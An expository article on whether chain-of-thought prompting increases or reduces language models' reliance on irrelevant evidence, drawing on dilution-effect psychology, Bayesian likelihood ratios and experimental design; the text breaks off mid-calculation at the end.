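# Chain-of-thought prompting and language models' reliance on irrelevant evidence

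## Language models, chain-of-thought prompting and the question

Chain-of-thought prompting means using instructions or examples to get a language model to write out reasoning before its answer. Researchers introduced the technique in 2022, and it made the models of that time much better at arithmetic and logic puzzles. People also ask language models for judgements, such as a rating, a forecast or an opinion on who was at fault. These requests often include facts that should not affect the answer, and it is much less clear whether written reasoning helps a model ignore them.

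A student called Robert studies three hours a week, and a language model has to predict his grade point average, an American measure with a top mark of 4.0. Three hours is very little, so a low prediction is sensible. The model is then told that Robert also plays tennis or racquetball three or four times a month. In *Accountability*, the psychologists Tetlock and Boettger (1989) gave undergraduates similar descriptions of Robert. They included extra details, such as the tennis, only if at least 80% of a separate group of students had rated them worthless for predicting grades. People who read such details alongside the hours of study still tend to make a less extreme prediction, which psychologists call the dilution effect. A model might do the same. If it predicts 2.2 from the hours alone and 2.5 with the tennis included (invented figures), the tennis has affected the prediction when it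 should have made no difference.

If the model writes a paragraph of reasoning before predicting Robert's grades, the reasoning could help it filter out irrelevant facts. It might write that a few games of tennis a month reveal nothing about grades, and base its prediction on the three hours. Or the model, asked for reasons, could treat the tennis as relevant because it is in the prompt. It might write that regular sport suggests discipline or a well-organised week, so Robert's three hours may achieve more than another student's would. That inference sounds reasonable, so the second possibility should be taken as seriously as the first. Tetlock and Boettger considered the same two possibilities for people who expect to explain themselves. They predicted that such people would work harder to fit in all the evidence rather than become more selective about it.

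The first question is whether a model relies more on irrelevant facts, or less, when it reasons before giving its verdict (its final answer, rating, choice or probability). The second is whether that depends on the kind of irrelevant fact. Playing tennis doesn't suggest any particular grade, but an arbitrary number printed beside the question might shift the prediction towards that number. The third is whether people who must justify their judgements show the same pattern.

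### One token at a time

A language model estimates a probability distribution over text (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022). It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

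Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is then

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Everything to the right of the bar is input. The user's words are there, and so is everything the model has written so far.

Under direct answering, the model gives its verdict *v* without first writing any reasoning, so *v* comes from P(*v* | *x*). With reasoning, the model first writes a text *z*, and *v* then comes from P(*v* | *x*, *z*). The tennis can therefore affect the verdict both through the prompt and through anything the model writes about it in *z*. A line dismissing the tennis becomes part of the input, as does a line about discipline. Even after a dismissal, the original fact stays in the prompt, and the model still conditions on it when it writes the verdict.

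Kojima and colleagues ran the model twice. The first run produced the reasoning. For the second, they combined the question, the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" into a new prompt for the model to complete, so the model received its own reasoning as input in the same way as the question.

Order matters for the same reason. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model stated an answer before working it out. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, was asked how much water a mixture of two drinks contains. It wrote "16 liters", reached the correct figure of 15 a few steps later, and then kept calculating until it had reaffirmed 16. The early 16 was part of the input to every later step, but one example can't prove that it caused the model to continue past the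 correct answer, and they chose this problem because it shows a contrast between models.

### Worked examples and "think step by step"

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the model a few solved problems, usually eight, before the one it had to solve. This was already common practice, but the solved problems usually contained only a question and an answer, and they added the working. In one of their examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution shows that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6 to get 11. In the paper's illustration, the model then has to solve a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the examples had no working. With working included, it wrote that 23 minus 20 leaves 3 and that 3 plus 6 makes 9, and it answered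 9.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, according to figures tabulated by Kojima and colleagues. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Wei and colleagues saw improvements only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than they did without chain-of-thought prompting.

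Two of their control conditions help explain why the reasoning text improves answers. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, as many as the characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. This gave it extra tokens to compute with, but no content. In the other, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, as a post-hoc explanation. Both conditions scored about the same as ordinary prompting. So for arithmetic, the text must have meaningful content and come before the answer to improve performance.

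Kojima and colleagues showed a few months later that the examples were unnecessary. They started the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", using the same sentence for every task. With a then-current OpenAI model, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Worked examples still scored higher, but the sentence took no effort to write and became the standard way to get a model to reason in experiments.

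Neither technique helped on every task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the same sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. On single-step arithmetic problems, the easiest kind, Wei and colleagues found very small gains or small losses. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a later meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues of more than 100 papers, and concludes that written reasoning helps most on tasks with a strong symbolic or compositional structure. It adds that putting thoughts into words may hurt performance on tasks that people solve without doing so. Predicting Robert's grades has little symbolic or compositional structure, since no calculation leads from three hours a week to a grade point average. The successes of 2022 are therefore weak grounds for expecting reasoning to improve the prediction.

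### Models that reason unasked

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Willison (2024) recorded in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that OpenAI described them as designed to spend more time thinking before they respond. They were early reasoning models, which developers train to produce a long reasoning text before answering, without the user asking for it. These models still generate text through the token loop. According to OpenAI's current documentation, its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one problem. Users can't read these tokens, but the tokens take up room in the context window, the stretch of text the model can condition on, as visible ones do.

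Users could soon set a reasoning budget, which caps the number of tokens that a reasoning model may use before it answers. AWS's *Extended thinking* (2026), a guide from Amazon's cloud business, tells users of some Claude models to set one whenever they turn reasoning on. Budgets are convenient for experimenters, who can have the same model answer the same question with a small budget and a large one. But developers are already retiring them. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide to the company's current models, describes effort levels from "low" to "max" instead. A level guides how readily and how deeply the model reasons, but it doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens. The only hard cap covers the reasoning and the answer together.

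Some models no longer let users turn reasoning off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set reasoning effort to "none". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 always has adaptive reasoning on, so the model determines for each request whether to reason and how much. In Anthropic's tests, telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from reasoning at medium effort and above.

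In June 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested the instruction "think step by step" on reasoning models and ordinary ones in *Prompting Science Report 2*. Reasoning models showed marginal gains in accuracy, if any, and their answers became considerably slower and longer. Ordinary models gained a little on average, but their answers also became more variable, and some got questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. The instruction had little effect on the many recent models that write some reasoning without being asked. OpenAI had already told users of its o-series models to leave the phrase out, as The Decoder reported in *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*.

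Pushkin and colleagues found something similar in small models that are now fairly old. Mathstral, a model specialised for mathematics, scored 83.8% on GSM8K when given only the question. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised its score to 86.1%. With worked examples from the dataset, the original 2022 technique, it scored at most 74.2%. Llama, which isn't specialised for mathematics, still gained 14 points from "Let's think step by step".

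These results compare a model that was asked to reason with one that wasn't, and the second may reason anyway, so they don't show that reasoning itself has stopped mattering. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the 2025 report in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, and they measured how much it can matter. They collected two kinds of direct answer. For requested answers, they asked the model for the final answer without any working. For forced answers, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 tokens, which left no room to reason. They ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought prompting improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested answers and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. The model went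 past 16 tokens on 79% of the requested answers, and a judge who read a sample of its long answers found a step of reasoning in every one.

Ariel and colleagues acknowledge that starting a model's reply for it can itself change how some models answer, so the 16 points are not a pure measure of reasoning either. Still, the lesson applies to the Robert example. If an experimenter finds that the detail about tennis shifts a model's prediction equally with and without "think step by step", reasoning may make no difference to how much weight the model gives that detail, or the model may have reasoned both times.

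How likely that is depends partly on the form of the question. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning off, or as low as it would go, in six models and had a judge look for explicit inference in any text before the answer. They found it in about 5% of replies to yes/no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and nearly all replies to open-ended ones. A strict instruction to answer without reasoning reduced the first two figures to 0.1% and 5%, but the open-ended figure only fell to 62%. The open-ended questions were all mathematics, so a guess at somebody's grades might prompt less working. However, the ranking was the same when they rewrote one set of multiple-choice questions in the other two forms and tested one model. An experimenter who asks whether Robert's average will exceed 2.5, yes or no, therefore has a better chance of getting a direct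 answer than one who asks for the number.

Conversely, a condition meant to include reasoning may contain none. Adaptive models skip reasoning on requests that look simple, as a prediction based on three hours of study and some tennis does. Experiments on older models can compare reasoning with no reasoning more or less cleanly, but on the newest flagship models, experimenters can usually compare only low effort with high effort. OpenAI and Anthropic both report the number of reasoning tokens with each response, so experimenters can at least check afterwards which predictions came with reasoning.

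## What makes a piece of evidence irrelevant

A fact is irrelevant to a conclusion if, given the other evidence, it is equally probable whether the conclusion is true or false. Suppose the conclusion is that Robert's grades are below average. His tennis is irrelevant if, among students who study three hours a week, those with below-average grades are as likely to play as those with better ones. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. For a conclusion *H*, a new fact *e* and the other evidence *k*, it is

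$$LR(e)=\frac{P(e\mid H,k)}{P(e\mid \text{not }H,k)}$$

Under Bayes' rule, the new odds on *H* are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose the odds that Robert has below-average grades are even before we know anything about his habits. We then learn that he studies only three hours a week, which is four times as common among students with below-average grades as among other students (an invented figure). The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. We also learn three facts from Tetlock and Boettger's materials: Robert plays tennis, his friends think he is honest, and he describes himself as cheerful. If each fact is equally common in both groups, its likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds are 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4 to 1 and the probability is still 80%.

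The phrase "given the other evidence" matters because one fact can change the relevance of another. Knowing only that the burglar wore size 11 shoes, or only the defendant's shoe size, doesn't help determine whether the defendant did it, but the two facts together may be incriminating. Other evidence can also make a fact less relevant. A room-mate's remark that Robert is rarely at his desk would suggest poor grades, but it adds little for a judge who already knows how many hours he studies.

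When the prediction is a number, such as a student's grade average, a fact is irrelevant only if it is equally probable at every possible value. A habit typical of middling students might be just as common among strong students as among weak ones, but it would still be a good reason to predict a grade average near the middle.

### Averaging and similarity

One explanation of the dilution effect is that people average where they should multiply. A judge who does this treats each fact as a separate estimate. The study hours suggest 0.8, each neutral fact suggests 0.5, and the verdict is the mean:

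$$\frac{0.8+0.5+0.5+0.5}{4}=0.575$$

The judge's estimate has fallen from 80% to 57.5%, even though the neutral facts gave no reason to change it. The mistake is to treat a fact that provides no information as evidence for a probability of 50%. Giving the neutral facts less weight reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If each gets a tenth of the weight of the study hours, the estimate still falls to 73%. Averaging can even make weak supporting evidence lower the estimate. A fact with a ratio of 1.5, which would give 60% by itself, should raise an estimate of 80% to about 86%, but averaging 80% and 60% gives 70%.

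The averaging account goes back to Troutman and Shanteau (1977), an early study of dilution outside social judgement. In laboratory tasks with marbles or balls, participants judge which container a sample came from. Because the experimenter filled the containers and knows the exact ratios, it is easy to show that participants make an error when they let an uninformative draw weaken their judgement.

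Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) attributed dilution to similarity instead. They drew on Kahneman and Tversky's idea that people predict whichever outcome most resembles the person they are judging. Resemblance increases with the features that the person and the outcome share, and decreases with the features that only one of them has. A student who studies three hours a week fits the common picture of someone with bad grades. Tennis and houseplants are not part of that picture, so adding them to Robert's description makes him resemble it less, even if nobody thinks that houseplants improve grades.

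The two accounts make different predictions about irrelevant details that do fit the stereotype. Imagine that students rate owning a beanbag as worthless for predicting grades, but find it easy to picture a lazy student in one. Simple averaging implies that the beanbag will weaken the prediction of bad grades, while similarity implies that it will strengthen it. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, concluded from two experiments that irrelevant details can weaken a prediction, strengthen it, or leave it unchanged, depending on how typical they are. Averaging alone can't easily explain this. Anyone testing a language model should therefore check whether irrelevant details make its verdicts more extreme as well as less extreme, because opposite effects could cancel out in an average and make the model seem unaffected.

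A drop in confidence doesn't show which judgement was wrong. If the study hours justify 80% confidence, someone who starts at 90% and drops to 80% after reading about tennis has been inconsistent, but their second judgement is correct. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* describes an experiment that can distinguish overrating the original evidence from underrating it after irrelevant information is added. Participants judged likelihood ratios directly for simple perceptual stimuli, so the experimenters could check the accuracy of each judgement as well as the order of the judgements.

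### Neutral facts, cues and extraneous factors

The tennis is a neutral fact because it favours no particular grade. A cue is irrelevant evidence that does point to a particular answer, such as an arbitrary number printed beside the question or a suggested answer planted by an experimenter. An experimenter can predict which way a cue will push the verdict, which makes its influence easier to detect. Whether a number or suggestion is irrelevant depends on where it came from. The number 2.9 has a likelihood ratio of 1 if it came from a roulette wheel, but a very different one if it came from the university registrar.

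An extraneous factor is a fact that the judge must disregard under the legal or moral standard in force, even if its likelihood ratio differs from 1. If likeable people commit slightly fewer burglaries than others, a forecaster who only wanted to be right about whether the defendant did it should give his likeability a little weight. A court still tells jurors to ignore it, because the court is supposed to convict people for what they did and because counting likeability would give likeable burglars an advantage. A judge who follows this rule may therefore lose some accuracy.

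The standard for relevance also changes with the question. A court may disregard a defendant's remorse when deciding guilt but consider it when sentencing. An experimenter testing whether a model ignores such a fact must therefore state the standard in the prompt, or choose one so familiar that nobody could doubt it applies. Otherwise, a model that uses the fact may be answering a different question.

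### Hard cases

A person who describes a quarrel with a flatmate and asks who was in the wrong might also admit to losing their temper often. The admission is evidence about who started shouting if the account leaves that open, but it adds almost nothing on that point if the account makes clear that the flatmate did. Even then, it may be relevant to blame, since a fifth outburst in a month is arguably worse than a first. Whether it should count depends on whether the question is about this quarrel or about how the person treats people in general. An experimenter who adds the admission and calls any increase in blame a bias is assuming that the question is only about this quarrel.

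A suggested answer is harder still, because the user who offers it may be an expert. Take a question with four options, and a user who picks the right one with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. If the user suggests B, the likelihood ratio for B against any other single option is

$$\frac{q}{(1-q)/3}$$

The ratio is 1 for a user who is guessing (*q* = 0.25) and 7 for a user who is right 70% of the time, so a judge who ignored the second user's suggestion would discard good evidence. Experimenters often choose the suggested answer themselves, so they can be sure that it is worthless as evidence, but the model lacks this information unless the prompt reveals how they chose it. A suggestion is more clearly irrelevant when the model can work out the answer for certain, as in arithmetic, because a correct calculation already settles the answer.

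The last case is a named victim set against a statistical group. An appeal for one child with a name and a photograph may attract more help than an appeal for thousands of children described in figures. If the question is where a donation does the most good, the number of children matters but the name is irrelevant. But the two appeals also differ in the number of victims and often in how certain it is that a given person will suffer. Some moral philosophers think this certainty matters, and that one person facing certain death has a stronger claim than many people who each face a small risk. A fair test would describe one child in the same danger both times and change only whether the child is named.

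### The conversational objection

The discussion so far treats the tennis as just a fact about Robert, but somebody chose to mention it. Tetlock and Boettger used this point to raise a four-step objection to their own experiment, which is that dilution may not be an error at all.

1. In a cooperative conversation, speakers normally mention only what matters to its purpose.
2. An experimenter who describes Robert to a participant is taking part in such a conversation.
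3. The participant therefore has reason to believe that the tennis bears on Robert's grades.
4. It is reasonable to let a fact affect a prediction if one has reason to believe that it matters.

The claim about speakers comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of how people explain things to each other, summarises his maxims, which include being relevant and not giving more information than the occasion requires. The participant learns that Robert plays tennis and also that someone thought this worth mentioning. The fact that he plays tennis may have a likelihood ratio of 1 even when the decision to mention it does not.

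It is less clear that participants are in an ordinary conversation. Tetlock and Boettger told them that they might not find the information useful, and that they should predict about 3.0, the average at Berkeley, if they had no useful information. This allowed participants to ignore the detail about tennis, though they may still have assumed it was included for a reason.

Believing that a fact matters also doesn't by itself justify a more moderate prediction. If the tennis is as likely to count for Robert as against him, the possibilities cancel and the ratio is 1 again. To justify moderation, the participant must infer something more, for instance that an experimenter who thought three hours settled the matter would have stopped there. People might well reason like that, but the objection holds only if they do. Tetlock and Boettger also suggested a limit to it. Nobody could connect Robert's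 grades to methane storms on Jupiter, so mentioning the storms should produce no dilution and would mainly make the speaker seem irrational.

Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger (1996) tested the objection by changing what participants believed about how the facts were chosen. According to Miller, they told one group that the facts were a random selection from the person's history. This removed the conversational reason for using the tennis, because random selection doesn't imply relevance. Miller reports that the dilution effect then disappeared. His brief summary doesn't separate participants who expected to justify their predictions from those who didn't, so the result may not hold equally for both. The instruction may also have worked by alerting people that some of the facts could be worthless and prompting them to check.

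Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, likewise found no dilution when they gave participants reason to doubt that the usual conversational rules applied. They did this by warning half the participants that some of the information in a scenario about sales might not be relevant. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found weak support, if any, for their explanation. He also argued that dilution occurs whether or not people can assume that the irrelevant information is part of a meaningful communication. One of his examples was the accounting audit, where the auditor must assume that the other side may be deceptive. Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defended the original conclusion and criticised Kemmelmeier's alternative,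 which attributes dilution to people's motives.

Witnesses ramble, so a juror has less reason to assume that everything they mention matters. *The dilution effect* (Madsen, Hahn and Vorms, 2017) describes an experiment that tried to weaken this assumption by attributing evidence to witnesses rather than to the experimenter. Participants read about a killing in Paris and rated the probability that the defendant had assaulted the victim, before and after further evidence. The diagnostic evidence was that he had threatened the victim. The irrelevant evidence was that he walked with long strides and wore bright clothes. When witnesses supplied the evidence, the threats alone raised the average rating by about 7 points, but the threats and irrelevant details together lowered it by about 1. Without named witnesses, the average rating rose by about 9 points with the threats alone and about 5 with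 both kinds of evidence.

However, the witness who described the strides and clothes was also the unreliable one. In a second experiment, participants estimated how convinced a jury would be, and dilution appeared only when the irrelevant testimony came from the unreliable witness. Madsen and colleagues conclude from this that credibility matters. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because when they swapped the witnesses, the testimony about the threats came from the unreliable one and had already lowered the estimate from 64% to 56%, so there was no increase to dilute. Participants also knew that somebody had selected the testimony they were reading, even if that person no longer appeared as the speaker.

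Consumer research provides the strongest evidence against the objection. In *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002) found that irrelevant product information weakened people's belief that a product would deliver a benefit, even after they had acknowledged its irrelevance. Those people can't also claim to have trusted the speaker's judgement. Conversational assumptions probably cause some dilution, since calling them into question eliminated it in two sets of experiments, but they don't account for all of it.

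The premise about speakers often holds for prompts. People mostly write to models to get something done, and they leave out what they think doesn't matter. The text that models learn from has the same tendency, and it is extreme in school word problems. The cafeteria problem from Wei and colleagues contains three numbers, and the solution uses all three. A model trained on such text could easily learn that whatever appears in a question goes into the answer, which would be right most of the time.

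The premise fails when nobody has selected the facts one by one. A user may paste in a whole email thread, or a program may add search results automatically. In these cases the user didn't intend an irrelevant sentence as a hint, and a model that treats it as one has made a mistake. Experimenters can adapt the 1996 instruction by stating in the prompt that the details were selected at random. If the detail about tennis still shifts the prediction, conversational assumptions are a weak justification. When the prompt states a rule against using an extraneous factor, they don't justify using it at all, because the rule applies however the fact came up.

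### How researchers certify irrelevance

Researchers rarely have the data to calculate a likelihood ratio for a fact such as playing tennis, so they ask people whether it is informative. In Tetlock and Boettger's pretest, 45 students marked each of 50 facts about a student as a sign of very high grades, a sign of very low grades, or uninformative. They did the same with 54 facts for a second task about a psychotherapy patient. Because facts that seem uninformative individually might be informative together, another 15 people judged the chosen neutral facts about the student in combination. They saw no reason to expect better or worse grades than average.

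Another 40 people checked whether the neutral facts suggested an average student. If a fact does suggest this, it is a good reason to predict an average grade, and lowering the prediction towards 3.0 would not be an error. More than 80% of these raters classed each neutral fact as uninformative rather than as a sign of an average student. They were willing to use the "average" category, since more than half of them applied it to 15 of the 50 facts they rated.

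These checks are unusually careful, but people rated the neutral facts alone and then with each other, not alongside the three hours of study. The definition requires a ratio of 1 given the other evidence, and a detail about sport could mean something different for a student who barely studies. The ratings also record opinion, and 80% agreement allows one rater in five to see some value in a fact. Opinion may be enough to show that people are inconsistent, since someone who calls the tennis worthless and then uses it contradicts their own judgment. An experimenter can test a model for the same inconsistency by asking it to rate each fact in a separate conversation.

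Experiments on models often use hundreds or thousands of altered texts, and a program or another model may write the alterations. Careful researchers then have people compare a sample of the altered texts with the originals to check that the right answer is the same and that nothing else of substance has changed. For example, "Robert plays tennis for the university" looks like a small variation, but it may imply a scholarship that requires a minimum grade average. Even if the reviewers find no faults in 100 texts, about 3% of all the altered texts could still be faulty, which is a serious problem if the added fact changes the verdict in only 4% of cases.

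## Asking for a justification, and measuring what it changes

Once an experimenter has a fact that people agree is irrelevant, such as Robert's tennis, the next choice is how to ask the model for a justification. Researchers do at least five different things under this heading, and a result from one needn't hold for the others:

- The model writes its reasons and then gives the verdict (chain-of-thought prompting).
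- The model gives the verdict and then its reasons (a post-hoc explanation).
- The prompt warns that somebody will question the judge about the verdict.
- The experimenter gives a reasoning model a larger reasoning budget.
- The experimenter compares a reasoning model with an ordinary one.

### Reasons before the verdict and after it

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split chain-of-thought prompting into two stages. Write *Q* for the prompt, *R* for the reasons and *A* for the verdict. The probability that the model writes particular reasons and then gives a particular verdict is

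$$P(A,R\mid Q)=P(R\mid Q)\,P(A\mid Q,R)$$

The tennis is part of *Q*, so it can act through either factor.

Suppose the question is whether Robert's average will exceed 2.5 (all figures here are invented). Without the tennis, 10% of the model's reasoning texts describe Robert as disciplined, and with it 40% do. After such a text the model answers yes 60% of the time, and after any other text 20% of the time. The overall chance of a yes is

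$$0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.2=0.24\quad\text{without the tennis}$$

$$0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.2=0.36\quad\text{with the tennis}$$

Mentioning tennis has raised the chance of a yes by 12 points, entirely by changing the reasons. An experimenter can test the second stage separately by pasting the same reasoning text into prompts that mention tennis and prompts that don't.

Wan and colleagues also found signs that a model's initial leaning shapes its reasons. They estimated this leaning from the model's probabilities when it answered directly. When Mistral-7B, a small open model, strongly favoured one option on a commonsense question, it tended to write shorter reasons, which more often supported that option. Easy questions probably explain some of this, since a model can be confident, brief and consistent on them. But Mistral also tended to keep its answer when it was confidently wrong. If the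 tennis has already shifted the direct answer, the model may just give reasons for the shifted answer.

When the verdict comes first, the model generates the two parts in the other order:

$$P(A,R\mid Q)=P(A\mid Q)\,P(R\mid Q,A)$$

The reasons are no longer among the inputs to the verdict, so they can't affect it. The instruction to give reasons afterwards still can, because it is part of *Q*. A model may therefore give a different verdict with this instruction than without it.

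An experiment in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the two influences. Three models answered as American residents with a stated party and housing situation, and rated their support for affordable housing near their home. Each model answered the same prompts in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by a choice. The table shows the share of choices that matched those in the choice-only format.

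| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

Asking Qwen and Gemma to explain their choices made little difference unless the explanation came before the choice. About a fifth of Phi's choices changed even when the explanation came afterwards. The instruction may not have caused all of these changes. Cai and colleagues ran each prompt once per format, and the models chose their words with some randomness, so two choice-only runs might also have disagreed. The models also answered several questions per session, so explaining one answer may have influenced the next.

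An average can also hide changes in individual choices. When the explanation came first, 15.3% of Phi's choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive, so its mean rating barely moved.

Putting the justification before the answer can have only a small effect on accuracy. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), a study of fact-checking, reports that this order raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5% to 88.0%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on a different task, a structured reasoning prompt lost its benefit when the model had to state its conclusion first.

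The argument from order applies only to models that write one token at a time. The fact-checking study also tested LLaDA, a diffusion model, which fills in a whole reply over repeated passes. LLaDA's final verdict appeared in the first few passes, regardless of the order specified in the prompt.

### Warnings, budgets and different models

A person warned about later questions can think longer before answering, but for a model that must answer directly, the warning only adds a few words of input. If the model is free to reason first, the warning may also change the reasoning it writes. An experimenter who adds the warning without controlling the reasoning therefore can't tell whether the added words or the different reasoning changed the verdict.

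This matters when researchers borrow designs from psychology. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) includes a task on legal blame and cites Lerner and colleagues (1998) for the findings that anger makes people blame and punish more and that accountability weakens this effect. To test a model for the same pattern, an experimenter would need to try the accountability warning both with and without having the model write out its reasons.

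Raising the limit on reasoning tokens doesn't guarantee more reasoning. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens from four models and logged how many they used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0, 437, 575 and 620 tokens, so raising the limit eightfold from 1,024 to 8,192 increased its reasoning by only 42%. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, because the service that routed the requests converted all three limits to the same effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 reasoning model averaged over 1,000 tokens even with a limit of zero. If Kraishan had recorded only the requested limits, the records would have misrepresented the treatment that three of the four models received.

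A comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary one is harder to interpret, because the two may differ in training as well as in how much they write. Kraishan could switch reasoning on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 without changing the model's parameters. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model had no such switch, so Kraishan compared each with a related model that was trained separately. If the tennis detail affected the related model's answer but not DeepSeek-R1's, the cause could be the reasoning text or the training.

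### Explanations and risky choices

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between gambles, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. They used three instructions, which asked for only "A" or "B", the letter plus one brief sentence of explanation, or the letter plus a brief mathematical explanation. They repeated every question ten times and compared each model's choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. In the example, that agent would choose the 80% chance of 5,000 because its expected payoff is 4,000.

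Asking most ordinary models for a one-sentence explanation brought their choices closer to the agent's, but asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed part of that change. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, because both kinds of explanation made its choices less like the agent's. Several reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the ordinary models' pattern, and two open reasoning models changed markedly only when asked for mathematics. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training may write more when asked for mathematics without choosing any better.

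It isn't clear that the written explanations caused any of this. A model asked for the letter "plus" an explanation may give the letter first, in which case the explanation comes too late to affect it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate this order from the reverse. They also used only three basic pairs of gambles, varied in wording and presentation, so the pattern could depend on those three.

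The study shows that asking for an explanation can change a model's choice, and that a longer explanation doesn't necessarily change it further in the same direction. Its main results don't show whether asking also changes the model's reliance on irrelevant evidence. Ge and colleagues had the data to test this, because they swapped the order of the two options, and order is irrelevant to which gamble is better. But their main results give only one order-sensitivity score per model, and the test would require a separate score for each instruction.

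### The crossed design

To measure whether justification changes reliance on irrelevant evidence, an experimenter needs four conditions: the evidence present or absent, each with justification and with direct answering. The items and the model must stay the same throughout. For Robert's predicted grade average, invented results might be:

| | Without the tennis | With the tennis | Effect of the tennis |
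|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 2.2 | 2.5 | +0.3 |
| Reasons first | 2.4 | 2.5 | +0.1 |

The interaction is the effect of the tennis with justification minus its effect without. With *Y* for the average verdict, *J* for justification, *D* for direct answering, and 1 or 0 for the tennis being present or absent, it is a difference of differences:

$$I=(Y_{J1}-Y_{J0})-(Y_{D1}-Y_{D0})$$

In this example, writing reasons reduced the influence of the tennis from 0.3 to 0.1, a change of −0.2. If an experimenter had tested only prompts that mention tennis, the prediction would have been 2.5 both times, and reasoning would have seemed to make no difference. Testing only prompts without tennis would have shown that reasoning raises the prediction by 0.2, but not whether it changes the influence of the tennis.

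When irrelevant evidence lowers the measure, a positive interaction means that reasoning reduced the harm. For example, if the evidence lowers accuracy by 10 points when the model answers directly and by 5 points when it gives reasons, the interaction is −5 − (−10) = +5.

Using the same items in every condition also makes the result more precise. Some items get high verdicts in all four conditions and others get low ones, and taking the difference between conditions for each item removes that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing scores this way wherever possible. If two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of their difference.

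The instructions must stay the same with and without the irrelevant facts. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes an easy mistake, in which an experimenter gives a model some facts with a strict instruction to use them, then creates a comparison condition by deleting both the facts and the instruction, which now seems pointless. The instruction alone can change scores a great deal. When the supplied facts were wrong, answers scored 0.005 out of 1 under a strict instruction and 0.231 under a permissive one. An experimenter who warns that some details may be worthless, but only in the prompts that mention tennis, makes the same mistake.

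Adding a pair of conditions in which the explanation comes after the verdict would help to identify the cause. If the tennis matters less even then, the instruction to explain is enough to account for the change. If it matters less only when the explanation comes first, the text of the explanation is probably the cause.

### Percentage points and log-odds

The scale of measurement can decide the sign of an interaction. Suppose irrelevant text lowers a model's accuracy from 50% to 40% under direct answering, and from 95% to 90% with chain-of-thought prompting. In percentage points, reasoning has halved the drop, from 10 to 5. Now convert each accuracy *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The direct drop is

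$$\ln\frac{0.50}{0.50}-\ln\frac{0.40}{0.60}=0-(-0.41)=0.41$$

and the drop with reasoning is
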